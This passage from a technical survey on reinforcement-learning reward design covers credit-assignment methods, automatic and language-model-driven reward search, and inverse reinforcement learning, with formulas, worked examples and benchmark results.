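| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

The researchers singled out the first four games for their long-delayed rewards, and the improvements there are large. In Bowling, the score arrives only at the end of a turn, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball. The researchers attribute most of the failures to the network, which learned too slowly in Breakout, produced spurious rewards in Hero and overfitted to the first levels of Qbert.

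### Judging an action in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action. Let $h_k(a \mid s, y)$ be the probability that the agent chose $a$ in state $s$, given that it reached state $y$ after $k$ steps. Bayes' rule gives

$$h_k(a \mid s, y) = \frac{P(s_k = y \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P(s_k = y \mid s)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{h_k(a \mid s,y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(s_k = y \mid s,a)}{P(s_k = y \mid s)}$$

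The ratio is the probability of the action given the outcome $y$, divided by its probability beforehand. It is 1 if the action did not change the chance of reaching $y$, above 1 if the action raised that chance and below 1 if the action lowered it.

The action value is the immediate reward plus later rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each state after $a$. Those probabilities equal the policy's ordinary probabilities multiplied by the ratio. Subtracting the value of the state then gives the advantage:

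$$A^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1} \gamma^k\Big(\frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\Big) r_k\Big]$$

where $r^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average immediate reward. In the corridor without coin flips, an agent that arrives at the door with the key must have taken it. The ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$ for taking the key and $0/0.5 = 0$ for skipping it, so the door's reward has a weight of +1 for taking and -1 for skipping. Half of all episodes earn that reward, so the advantages come out at +0.5 and -0.5. Each success updates both actions, including the one that the agent did not take.

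To estimate $h$, the researchers train a classifier to predict the earlier action from the two states. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is often easier than predicting all the states an action might lead to.

The researchers compared hindsight credit assignment with standard policy gradients on three small tasks, with 100 runs each. In one task, the first action leads to a final reward of +1 or -1 after a stretch of random rewards. Hindsight credit assignment performed best despite the noise. In another, it was quicker to find a shortcut that the agent rarely tried. The researchers designed the tasks to isolate particular difficulties and left open whether the method would scale to large neural networks.

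They also tried a version that conditions on the return instead of a later state. Its derivation assumes that every possible return could follow every action, which is false in the corridor. The formula correctly gives taking the key an advantage of 0.5, but gives skipping the key 0 instead of -0.5.

### Separating the door from the coin flips

The version that conditions on states does not reduce the noise from the coin flips. After the first choice, the agent's state always shows whether it has the key, so the ratio for taking the key is 2 or 0 at every step. Every coin flip therefore enters the estimate with a weight of +1 or -1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5, the same as that of the plain return.

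In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit reduces to the plain whole-episode policy gradient. Images and other detailed observations come close to meeting this condition because almost any action changes some detail. The noisy task in the original tests avoided the problem because its intermediate states looked the same whichever action the agent chose.

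Their remedy, **counterfactual contribution analysis** (COCOA), conditions on the rewarding outcome $u$ instead of the state:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

This coefficient measures how much more or less often the outcome follows the action than it follows the policy's usual behaviour. Coin flips are equally common with and without the key, so their coefficient is 0. The coefficient for the door's reward is +1 for taking the key and -1 for skipping it. An episode's estimate of the advantage of taking the key is then 1 if the agent took it and 0 if it did not. These estimates have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Once the coefficients are known, reducing the standard deviation from 4.5 to 0.5 cuts the number of episodes needed for a given precision about 80-fold.

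The researchers tested COCOA on a one-dimensional key-to-door task with apples of varying value and 100 steps between the key and the door. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as did an ideal method with perfect action values. Hindsight credit based on states did barely better than the plain policy gradient, and neither learned to fetch the key reliably in the available episodes. When neural networks had to estimate all the quantities, COCOA still learned from fewer episodes than the alternatives. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the distance to the door grew, while the other methods got worse.

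COCOA becomes less effective when it identifies outcomes only by the size of their reward and different outcomes have the same reward. Suppose the door's reward of 1 arrives separately from the last coin flip. An episode with the key then contains 11 rewards of +1 on average, and an episode without it contains 10. The probability that a given +1 came from an episode with the key is $11/21$, or about 0.52, which is hard for a classifier to distinguish from 0.5. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as some of the apples, the version that identified outcomes by reward size did noticeably worse. A version that learned features of the rewarding objects was unaffected.

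The coefficients also depend on the policy, so the classifier has to learn from the current policy's episodes and keep learning as the policy changes. The version that conditions on reward size can learn only from moments with a reward, so it has little data when rewards are sparse.

### Dividing the return and recalling the past

**Return decomposition** turns credit assignment into a regression problem. A network $\hat r$ assigns a reward to each step, and training minimises the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the episode's actual return:

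$$\Big(G - \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

A good fit does not guarantee that the credit goes to the right step. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for taking the key fits perfectly, but so does a reward of 0.05 for each of the 20 steps with the key. The second solution delays most of the credit. RUDDER adds back the remaining error. If a program does not do this, a poor fit can also change the best policy.

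Summing over a long episode takes a lot of computation. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) reduces this computation by fitting the return with random subsets of the steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes an even simpler approach, which divides the return equally among all steps. Minsky considered equal division weak, but averaging over many episodes can still show which actions tend to accompany high returns.

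**Temporal value transport**, the method of Hung and colleagues, uses an agent with a memory of past events. If the agent reaches the door and recalls picking up the key, the algorithm adds some of the value at the door to the reward for the moment it picked up the key, skipping the steps in between. However, recalling an event does not prove that it caused the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues call the method biased, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

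**Synthetic returns** estimate how much each past state contributed to a later reward. Ordinary temporal-difference learning then uses this estimate as a reward at the earlier state. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* reports that this method succeeded on several tasks where temporal-difference learning alone failed, and that the estimates rose sharply just after critical actions.

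### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended return redistribution. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) accounts for the correlation between rewards at neighbouring steps of simulated robot tasks. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides a team's final reward among its members as well as over time, using a potential to keep the best policy unchanged. It reports faster learning and better final results than earlier methods in simulated combat and football games. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves rewards to events that help explain the outcome, without changing the total.

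*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replays a finished episode with some of its actions replaced by new choices from the policy. The replay reuses the recorded random events for as long as it matches the original episode, so comparing the two returns cancels much of the effect of luck. Each action's credit is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the action's contribution over all possible sets of replaced actions.

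In one test, the agent's first action chooses between a branch where the last of 100 actions decides the reward and a branch where the reward depends only on chance. Without added noise, several existing methods matched or beat the new one. With noise of standard deviation 3 on every reward, the new method beat PPO, the plain policy gradient and eight earlier credit assignment methods, including RUDDER, COCOA and synthetic returns. The replays doubled the simulation steps per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

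These tasks are still tiny, with only two actions. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER for comparison, uses a network with eight inputs and 16 hidden units. The inputs describe a task much like an example in the original RUDDER paper, in which a repairer must decide which brands of watch are worth repairing. There is now strong evidence for these methods in small tasks with long delays and noisy rewards, but little evidence in large practical systems.

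### The need for a first success

All these methods need some reward to trace. If every episode returns zero, RUDDER's network learns to predict zero throughout, so its prediction never changes and there is no credit to assign. Hindsight credit and COCOA multiply their weights by rewards of zero, so the credit is also zero. The Atari version of RUDDER starts training its network only after it has stored at least 32 samples and encountered different returns. This is why RUDDER could not help PPO in Montezuma's Revenge.

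Li and colleagues used a chain of positions to separate the two problems. At each position, the agent can move forward or take a shortcut that ends the episode for about half the value of the final reward. An agent that chooses at random completes a 15-step chain once in 32,768 episodes and a 25-step chain once in about 34 million, so the researchers gave every agent one recorded success at the start.

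Even with this help, all the earlier methods failed at 15 steps. The new method worked on longer chains, but only when the program also replayed important episodes more often. Otherwise, the many failures outweighed the single success. The experiment shows that credit assignment can remain hard after exploration has succeeded. It also confirms the objection, since the researchers had to supply the success themselves.

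The objection is weaker when partial success earns some reward, because the methods need returns that differ. In Bowling, for example, even a poor player knocks down some pins. Better credit assignment can also guide later exploration. In Venture, RUDDER learned to reward the agent for entering a room with treasure and then for approaching the treasure, as a designer might have done. But it could learn this only after the agent had found treasure, while Ace's reward for near misses helps before the robot has hit a ball.

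Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest using episodes from human experts to supply the first successes. Another option is to relabel a failed episode as a success at a different goal.

### Why hand-written rewards remain more common

None of the robots, racing agents or laboratory controllers described earlier relied on these methods. Any explanation for this is partly inference, because those systems are not a representative sample and credit assignment research does not measure how often engineers use its methods.

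The need for early successes is one likely cause, and the Montezuma's Revenge result supports this explanation. Another likely cause is that reward redistribution, like potential-based shaping, preserves the original task, so it cannot replace reward terms that add requirements, such as Gran Turismo Sophy's collision penalties.

The methods also help less when a simulator can measure progress directly. Li and colleagues expect their method to speed up learning very little when actions earn immediate rewards, as they do in most of the walking and racing systems. RUDDER's mixed Atari results fit this explanation, since its clearest gains came in games with long delays.

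The extra model can also fail, as RUDDER's errors on Atari show. To save computing time, its network processed only 512 steps at a time, so connections spanning more steps still depended on the ordinary value function. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov et al., 2021) identifies learning the probabilities used in hindsight methods from limited data as an open problem. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) proposes a more stable way to estimate the ratio. Finding out why a network credited the wrong frame also takes more work than reading a hand-written reward.

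On the chain task, Li and colleagues simulated 16 altered episodes for each real one, or 17 times as many steps in total. Their method needed fewer real episodes than the alternatives but did not reduce the total amount of simulation. A physical robot cannot return to the middle of an episode and try another action under the same conditions, so this approach would need an accurate simulator. RUDDER and COCOA can learn from recorded episodes alone, so the need for extra simulation does not explain why engineers seldom use them.

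## Searching automatically for a reward function

A program can take over the trial and error that most designers rely on. Its inner loop trains an agent on a candidate reward $r$, and its outer loop scores the trained agent on the task metric $J$ and uses the scores to choose new candidates. If $L(r)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm produces from $r$, the program is looking for

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; J\big(L(r)\big)$$

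The outer loop needs only one score per trained agent, so the task metric can be as sparse as a success check. The candidate reward can be dense to help the agent learn. If the inner loop always found the best policy for the reward it received, training on a candidate reward could never score higher than training on the task metric itself. The search therefore improves results only because the learner is limited, for example by too little time or too little exploration.

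### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward for a particular agent $A$. The designer specifies a set $R_A$ of candidate rewards, a range of environments $\mathcal{E}$ and a fitness function $F$, which plays the part of the task metric. The optimal reward is then

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\big[F(h)\big]$$

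where $h$ is everything that happens while $A$ learns in environment $E$ with reward $r$. Fitness covers the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes, so the answer depends on how the agent learns as well as on what the designer wants.

They tried 3,240 rewards in Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. Each agent used Q-learning for 75,000 steps. The best reward differed from the fitness function in every state but one:

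| State | Fitness | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | -0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | -0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Water adds nothing to fitness, yet every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in a hungry agent. Performance peaked with a penalty of 0.04, the gap between the first two rows. With much larger penalties, agents kept their thirst down but ate too seldom. P25, the study participant whose agent would drink forever, set the same gap at 1.3 and gave the agent a positive reward for standing at the water. The best reward gives -0.01 there, so an agent gains nothing by staying.

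The small negative rewards also seem to help exploration, because they make Q-learning's near-zero starting estimates too high, so the agent keeps trying new actions. A reward of zero for hunger cannot have this effect, and Singh and colleagues use this to explain why the simplest fitness-based rewards performed very poorly.

In another experiment, food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a hungry agent -0.01 when a box had just opened and -0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so they were ready when the food arrived, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then. The search had in effect found a process reward, but only because its fitness score included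 the second half of life, when opening boxes could lead to food.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call results of this kind weak mitigation of an agent's limited computing resources, because they show only that a helpful reward exists. Finding that reward takes a lot of computation. Testing each of the 3,240 Hungry Thirsty rewards for just one life takes 243 million steps, and the program repeated each test across many environments and learning settings. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) replaces the exhaustive search with an evolutionary one, which keeps and varies the most successful rewards.

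### Adjusting the reward by gradient

Neither approach suits a reward that is itself a neural network with thousands of parameters. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjust such a network while the agent is still learning. The agent receives the task reward plus $\lambda$ times a learned intrinsic reward $r_\eta(s,a)$, where $\eta$ stands for the network's parameters. After each batch of experience, the program makes two updates:

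$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{task}+\text{in}}(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{task}}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The inner update changes the policy to increase both rewards together. The outer update changes the intrinsic reward to increase the task reward alone. It uses the chain rule: a small change in $\eta$ would have produced a slightly different new policy $\theta'$, and that policy would have earned a slightly different task return. Since $\eta$ affects the policy only through the intrinsic rewards that follow each action, the second factor is

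$$\nabla_\eta\theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

for the action at step $t$. The other factor would normally require new episodes with the updated policy. To save data, the program reuses the old episodes and corrects for the change in each action's probability.

In the corridor with the key, the method would have to learn a positive intrinsic reward for taking the key. In its simplest form, the outer update uses the task return from the whole episode, where noise from the coin flips obscures the key's effect. Learning the reward is therefore as hard at first as learning the policy directly. Once learned, the reward helps because the agent receives it as soon as it takes the key.

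Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games. It beat the same agent without an intrinsic reward in all 15, by more than 10% in nine. It also beat a constant survival bonus in 13. These results somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of its settings per game and reported the best, but chose the size of the constant bonus using only two games.

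The tests on simulated robots are more convincing because the settings were the same for every task. The researchers gave the policy the accumulated task reward only once every 20 steps. Adding the intrinsic reward improved learning on four of five robots and made it worse on the fifth, a four-legged one. With only the intrinsic reward, the policy did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, better on one and worse on one. The task reward was still necessary in these runs because the outer update used it.

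Each outer update measures the effect of only one policy update, so it gives little credit to a reward for exploration whose benefits come much later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng et al., 2020) scores the intrinsic reward on the return over an agent's whole lifetime and trains it across many lifetimes. This is close to the 2009 definition, but uses a gradient instead of exhaustive search.

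Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considers a teacher who knows the best policy and its value function. The teacher wants a reward that is easy to read, keeps the best policy optimal and is informative. Informativeness is how much the learner's next update with that reward would improve its current policy, as measured by the task reward, so the same reward can be informative for one learner and useless for another.

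In the corridor, for example, suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of taking the key, and let $p$ be the probability of taking it. A reward of 1 for taking the key produces an average policy-gradient step proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the agent takes the key half the time and about 0.01 when it takes it 99% of the time. Once the agent takes the key reliably, a teacher should stop rewarding that and reward whatever the agent still gets wrong. Devidze tests such an adaptive teacher on small tasks, including one where the agent must fetch a key on its way to a goal. The scheme is circular in the same way as using $V^*$ as a potential. Devidze also develops a version without a teacher, in which the agent learns its own reward and adds exploration bonuses.

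### Learning the update rule instead

The same nested loops can search for a learning rule. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues presented DiscoRL, in which a network outputs targets for agents' policies and predictions. The outer loop adjusts this network so that agents earn more reward across many environments. The resulting rule outperformed hand-designed ones on the Atari benchmark.

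DiscoRL removes the need to design an update rule such as temporal-difference learning, but it still needs a reward, because both the agents and the outer loop depend on the rewards the environments provide. In Atari, the reward is the game's score. A robot that has to carry a package has no built-in score, so someone would have to write a reward before DiscoRL could train it. A better update rule might let the designer write a sparser reward, as long as the agent succeeds often enough to learn from it.

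### Language models that write reward code

A language model can write a reward function as a short program that reads the simulator's state. Engineers can read and edit the result like any hand-written reward, and it runs just as fast. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, established the usual procedure:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes a batch of reward functions.
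2. The program trains an agent on each reward and scores it on the task metric.
3. The model receives the best reward, its score and statistics on each term, and writes a new batch.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these statistics hide important differences. Two agents can fail in different ways and produce similar numbers, and an agent can succeed in a way nobody wanted. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. The success check only measured whether the package arrived, so the score gave no sign that the reward needed changing.

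### How the Reward Design Agent works

The Reward Design Agent adds a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 both as this model and to write the code. The model first breaks the instruction into subtasks, seven in the package task. It then writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks, and the program trains a separate policy on each function.

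The program records three episodes per policy. For every episode $k$ and subtask $j$, the vision-language model examines images from the video and the logged rewards, gives a score $s_{k,j}$ between 0 and 1, and explains it in words. The reward whose policy has the highest average score

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{k,j}$$

becomes the starting point for the next round. The model revises any unclear subtasks and writes new rewards that address the failures it found. A search has five rounds, with four candidates per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoids.

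One revision in the package task shows why the written explanations are useful. The robot was leaning on the box and moving it with its torso. The model gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and noted that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for touching it. It then rewrote the subtask to require both hands, and changed the reward for forward motion to

$$r_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{speed}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

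where $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure each hand's contact from 0 to 1. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the robot receives only a tenth of the reward for moving the box. Over the whole search, a score for how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the robot was already delivering the package reliably after the early rounds.

The generated code can still contain familiar mistakes. One example reward for this task gives 8 for success and up to 1.1 per step for everything else. With the discount factor of 0.98, a robot that kept earning 0.5 per step would receive a discounted return of about 25. If delivery ends the episode, the robot would get a higher return by stopping just short of the target than by delivering the package. In a log from the same task, a box came to rest very close to the target but never triggered the success signal,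 which is consistent with this problem.

### Results against human rewards and Eureka

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Eureka had the same language model, instructions and computing budget. The human dense rewards came from the benchmarks' developers, and the sparse reward was the success check alone. Besides success, the researchers measured alignment, for which a different model, GPT-4.1, watched videos and rated how well the robot followed the instruction:

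| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | 52% | 0.47 |
| Human dense | 74% | 0.68 | 5% | 0.16 |
| Sparse | 17% | 0.28 | 0% | 0.07 |

Both automatic methods clearly beat the human rewards on average. The comparison between the two is less clear, and the results for individual tasks explain why:

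| Task | Reward Design Agent, success | Eureka, success | Reward Design Agent, alignment | Eureka, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a charger | 67% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Stack cubes | 67% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Insert a peg | 67% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Roll a ball | 95% | 97% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid: deliver a package | 100% | 95% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid: push an object | 67% | 80% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
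| Humanoid: basketball | 0% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Eureka had the higher success rate on five tasks. The Reward Design Agent leads on ManiSkill only because of the charger task. Over the other 11 tasks, Eureka averages 95% and the Reward Design Agent 92%. Each task's success rate comes from three training runs, so a rate of 67% may mean that one run failed completely.

The alignment scores should also be treated with some caution. In the basketball task, GPT-4.1 gave full marks to the robots trained by the Reward Design Agent, even though they never scored a basket. The measure also favors the Reward Design Agent over Eureka, because the agent selects rewards by a similar video score, while Eureka selects them by success. Using a different model as the evaluator reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The package result is still good evidence, because anyone watching the videos can tell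 throwing from pushing.

An ablation on the charger and package tasks suggests that video analysis accounts for most of the improvement. Eureka alone averaged 50% success. Letting each round continue from the best earlier policy raised this to 55%, adding video analysis raised it to 83%, and adding subtasks raised it to 100%. The number of candidates also mattered. With one per round instead of eight, the full method succeeded only 20% of the time.

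Lee and colleagues found that the basketball attempt failed because rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring throws. Hand-written rewards can cause the same problem. Breaking a task into subtasks helps assign credit within each one, but a reward for an early subtask can stop the agent from ever reaching a later one.

### When the generated reward is wrong

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* studies searches that make only one to four calls to a language model, on small grid worlds with sparse rewards, several of which are versions of the key-and-door problem. A single call often produced a bad reward. In the larger DoorKey task, one reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Other rewards used the wrong numbers for actions or referred to variables that did not exist.

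The refined version trains an agent briefly, checks for warning signs such as a high reward with little success, and asks the model for a correction up to three times. The table shows average success rates over ten runs:

| Task | Sparse reward only | One call | After refinement | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
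| UnlockPickup | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

An added reward helped in the first three tasks, which have several stages. In the last two, which mainly require finding a route, agents did best with the sparse reward alone.

Much of the large apparent gain from refinement over a single call seems to come from telling the model what to avoid. The refined version received better instructions than the single-call version, including a list of common mistakes. When the researchers gave both versions the same information, the effect of refinement ranged from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16 across three language models and two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though with ten runs each, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. A simple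 search that wrote two candidates, kept the better one and revised it did at least as well as refinement for the same number of calls and episodes.

Automatic checks can also make a reward worse. The researchers applied theirs to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task has no success check, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The program therefore flagged reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed terms that had been helping. Agents trained with the resulting rewards reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained with the benchmark's ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes.

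### Keeping the best rewards

Eureka builds each round on the best reward of the previous one, so a bad round can lose a good reward. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a search that keeps the five best rewards found so far. It uses three prompts, which ask the language model for unusual rewards, careful repairs to the best reward, or a combination of two good ones. The prompt for unusual rewards produces 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the last.

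On each of six tasks from IsaacGym and eight two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands, R²E had a higher average score than human rewards and the earlier search methods tested. On IsaacGym, it averaged 2.49 on a scale where the sparse reward counts as 0 and the human reward as 1. RF-Agent, a recent method that searches a tree of rewards, averaged 2.15, and Eureka averaged 1.46.

These averages exaggerate the advantage over human designers, largely because of one cabinet-opening task. The human reward scored 0.12 on it and R²E's scored 1.00, which gives a rescaled score of about 8. Without that task, R²E averages 1.36, RF-Agent 1.26 and Eureka 1.13. The improvement is still consistent but much smaller. The researchers also report that a pool of five worked best on four of the tasks, which suggests some tuning on the test tasks may have helped.

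More searching helped throughout. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the best of the language model's first 16 rewards led to a score of 4.8, below the 6.3 from the human expert's reward. After 80 candidates, the score was 7.3.

### What people still supply

The generated code needs exact measurements from the simulator, such as the positions of the robot's hands and the velocity of the box in the package task. Someone also has to decide which variables the language model can use, and giving it more does not always help. In KeyCorridor, removing written descriptions of events from the available information raised success from 55% to 87% in a comparison with five runs each.

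R²E and Eureka choose rewards by their scores on a measure of task success, so a search can exploit a flaw in that measure just as an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. The thrown package is an example, and a more thorough search would be more likely to find such solutions. The Reward Design Agent uses video scores to choose rewards, but its example reward still includes a large term for the benchmark's success signal.

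**Instructions.** HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. Because their instruction for the package task required maintaining contact, the video analysis could count throwing as a failure. A designer who hadn't thought of throwing might have left that requirement out.

The search has to train an agent on every candidate reward function. A Reward Design Agent search takes 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. The humanoid search trains agents on 40 candidates for 10 million simulated steps each, or 400 million steps in total. A physical robot making 50 decisions a second would need about three months of continuous operation to take that many steps. The resulting reward function may also work well only with the training algorithm used in the search, as Booth and colleagues found for rewards tuned by hand, so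 an engineer who changes the algorithm may have to run the search again.

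## Learning rewards from demonstrations

A driver weighs speed against following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight each factor should get. Reward search would not help them much, because it needs a score for the finished drive, but they could demonstrate good driving.

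**Inverse reinforcement learning** looks for a reward under which an expert's demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. An agent can then train on that reward using ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that would make the expert right

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the basic method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$, and let $R$ list the reward of each state. If $V$ lists the value of each state under the expert's policy, then $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which a program can solve for $V$. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state and for every other action $a$,

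$$P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$$

The expert's action must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward that most clearly separates the expert's action from the next best one, and they subtract a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards. The penalty tends to push most rewards to exactly zero. This sparsity comes from the researchers' preference for simple answers, and the expert's true reward may be quite different.

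### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward and aimed only to perform as well as the expert. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has hit something. The return of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

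is the discounted total of each feature. If the agent's totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any weights whose absolute values add up to no more than 1. The agent can match the expert without knowing which weights are correct.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, and repeats until the margin is small.

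One of the researchers drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm found a policy that recognisably matched each one. The learned reward gave collisions a weight of -0.077 for the "nice" style and +0.234 for the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The nasty demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. The researchers picked each policy by inspection from 30 candidates.

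Two minutes is far less data than the theory requires. With the simulator's 15 features, the bound requires about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a return within a tenth of the largest possible one. This requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

### Allowing for imperfect experts

Suppose drivers choose between two routes that differ only in having one left turn or three, and they take the one-turn route on 80% of trips. If every driver behaved optimally, both routes would have to be equally good, and the weight on left turns would be zero. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that people choose better paths more often but not always. The probability of a path $\zeta$ is

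$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ contains the path's feature totals, $\theta$ contains the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all paths. Of all the distributions that match the expert's average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no further preferences between paths.

For the two routes, the formula gives

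$$P(\text{one turn}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta} + e^{3\theta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\theta}}$$

which equals 0.8 when $\theta \approx -0.69$. A program finds this weight by raising the likelihood of the observed trips. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the drivers' average feature count minus the model's:

| Weight $\theta$ | Probability of one-turn route | Model's average turns | Drivers' average turns | Gradient |
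|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.40 | -0.60 |
| -0.40 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.40 | -0.22 |
| -0.69 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 |

Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 features of this kind to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% when drivers were assumed to take the fastest route. A rival model that also learned the weights, but treated each junction as a separate choice, reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning the weights at all.

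The formula suits road maps, where an action has a known result. When outcomes are random, the tractable version predicts that the expert will favor risky actions even if they earn no more on average. For example, if one action gives a reward of +2 or -2 with equal probability and another always gives 0, the model weights the gamble by $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2 \approx 3.8$ and the safe action by 1, so it assigns the gamble a probability of 79%. A later version, maximum causal entropy, assigns the two actions equal probability. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular formulation at the time.

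### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even unlimited demonstrations leave the reward partly undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove exactly how much. For an expert who makes mistakes in the way the causal-entropy model assumes, two kinds of change to the reward are invisible:

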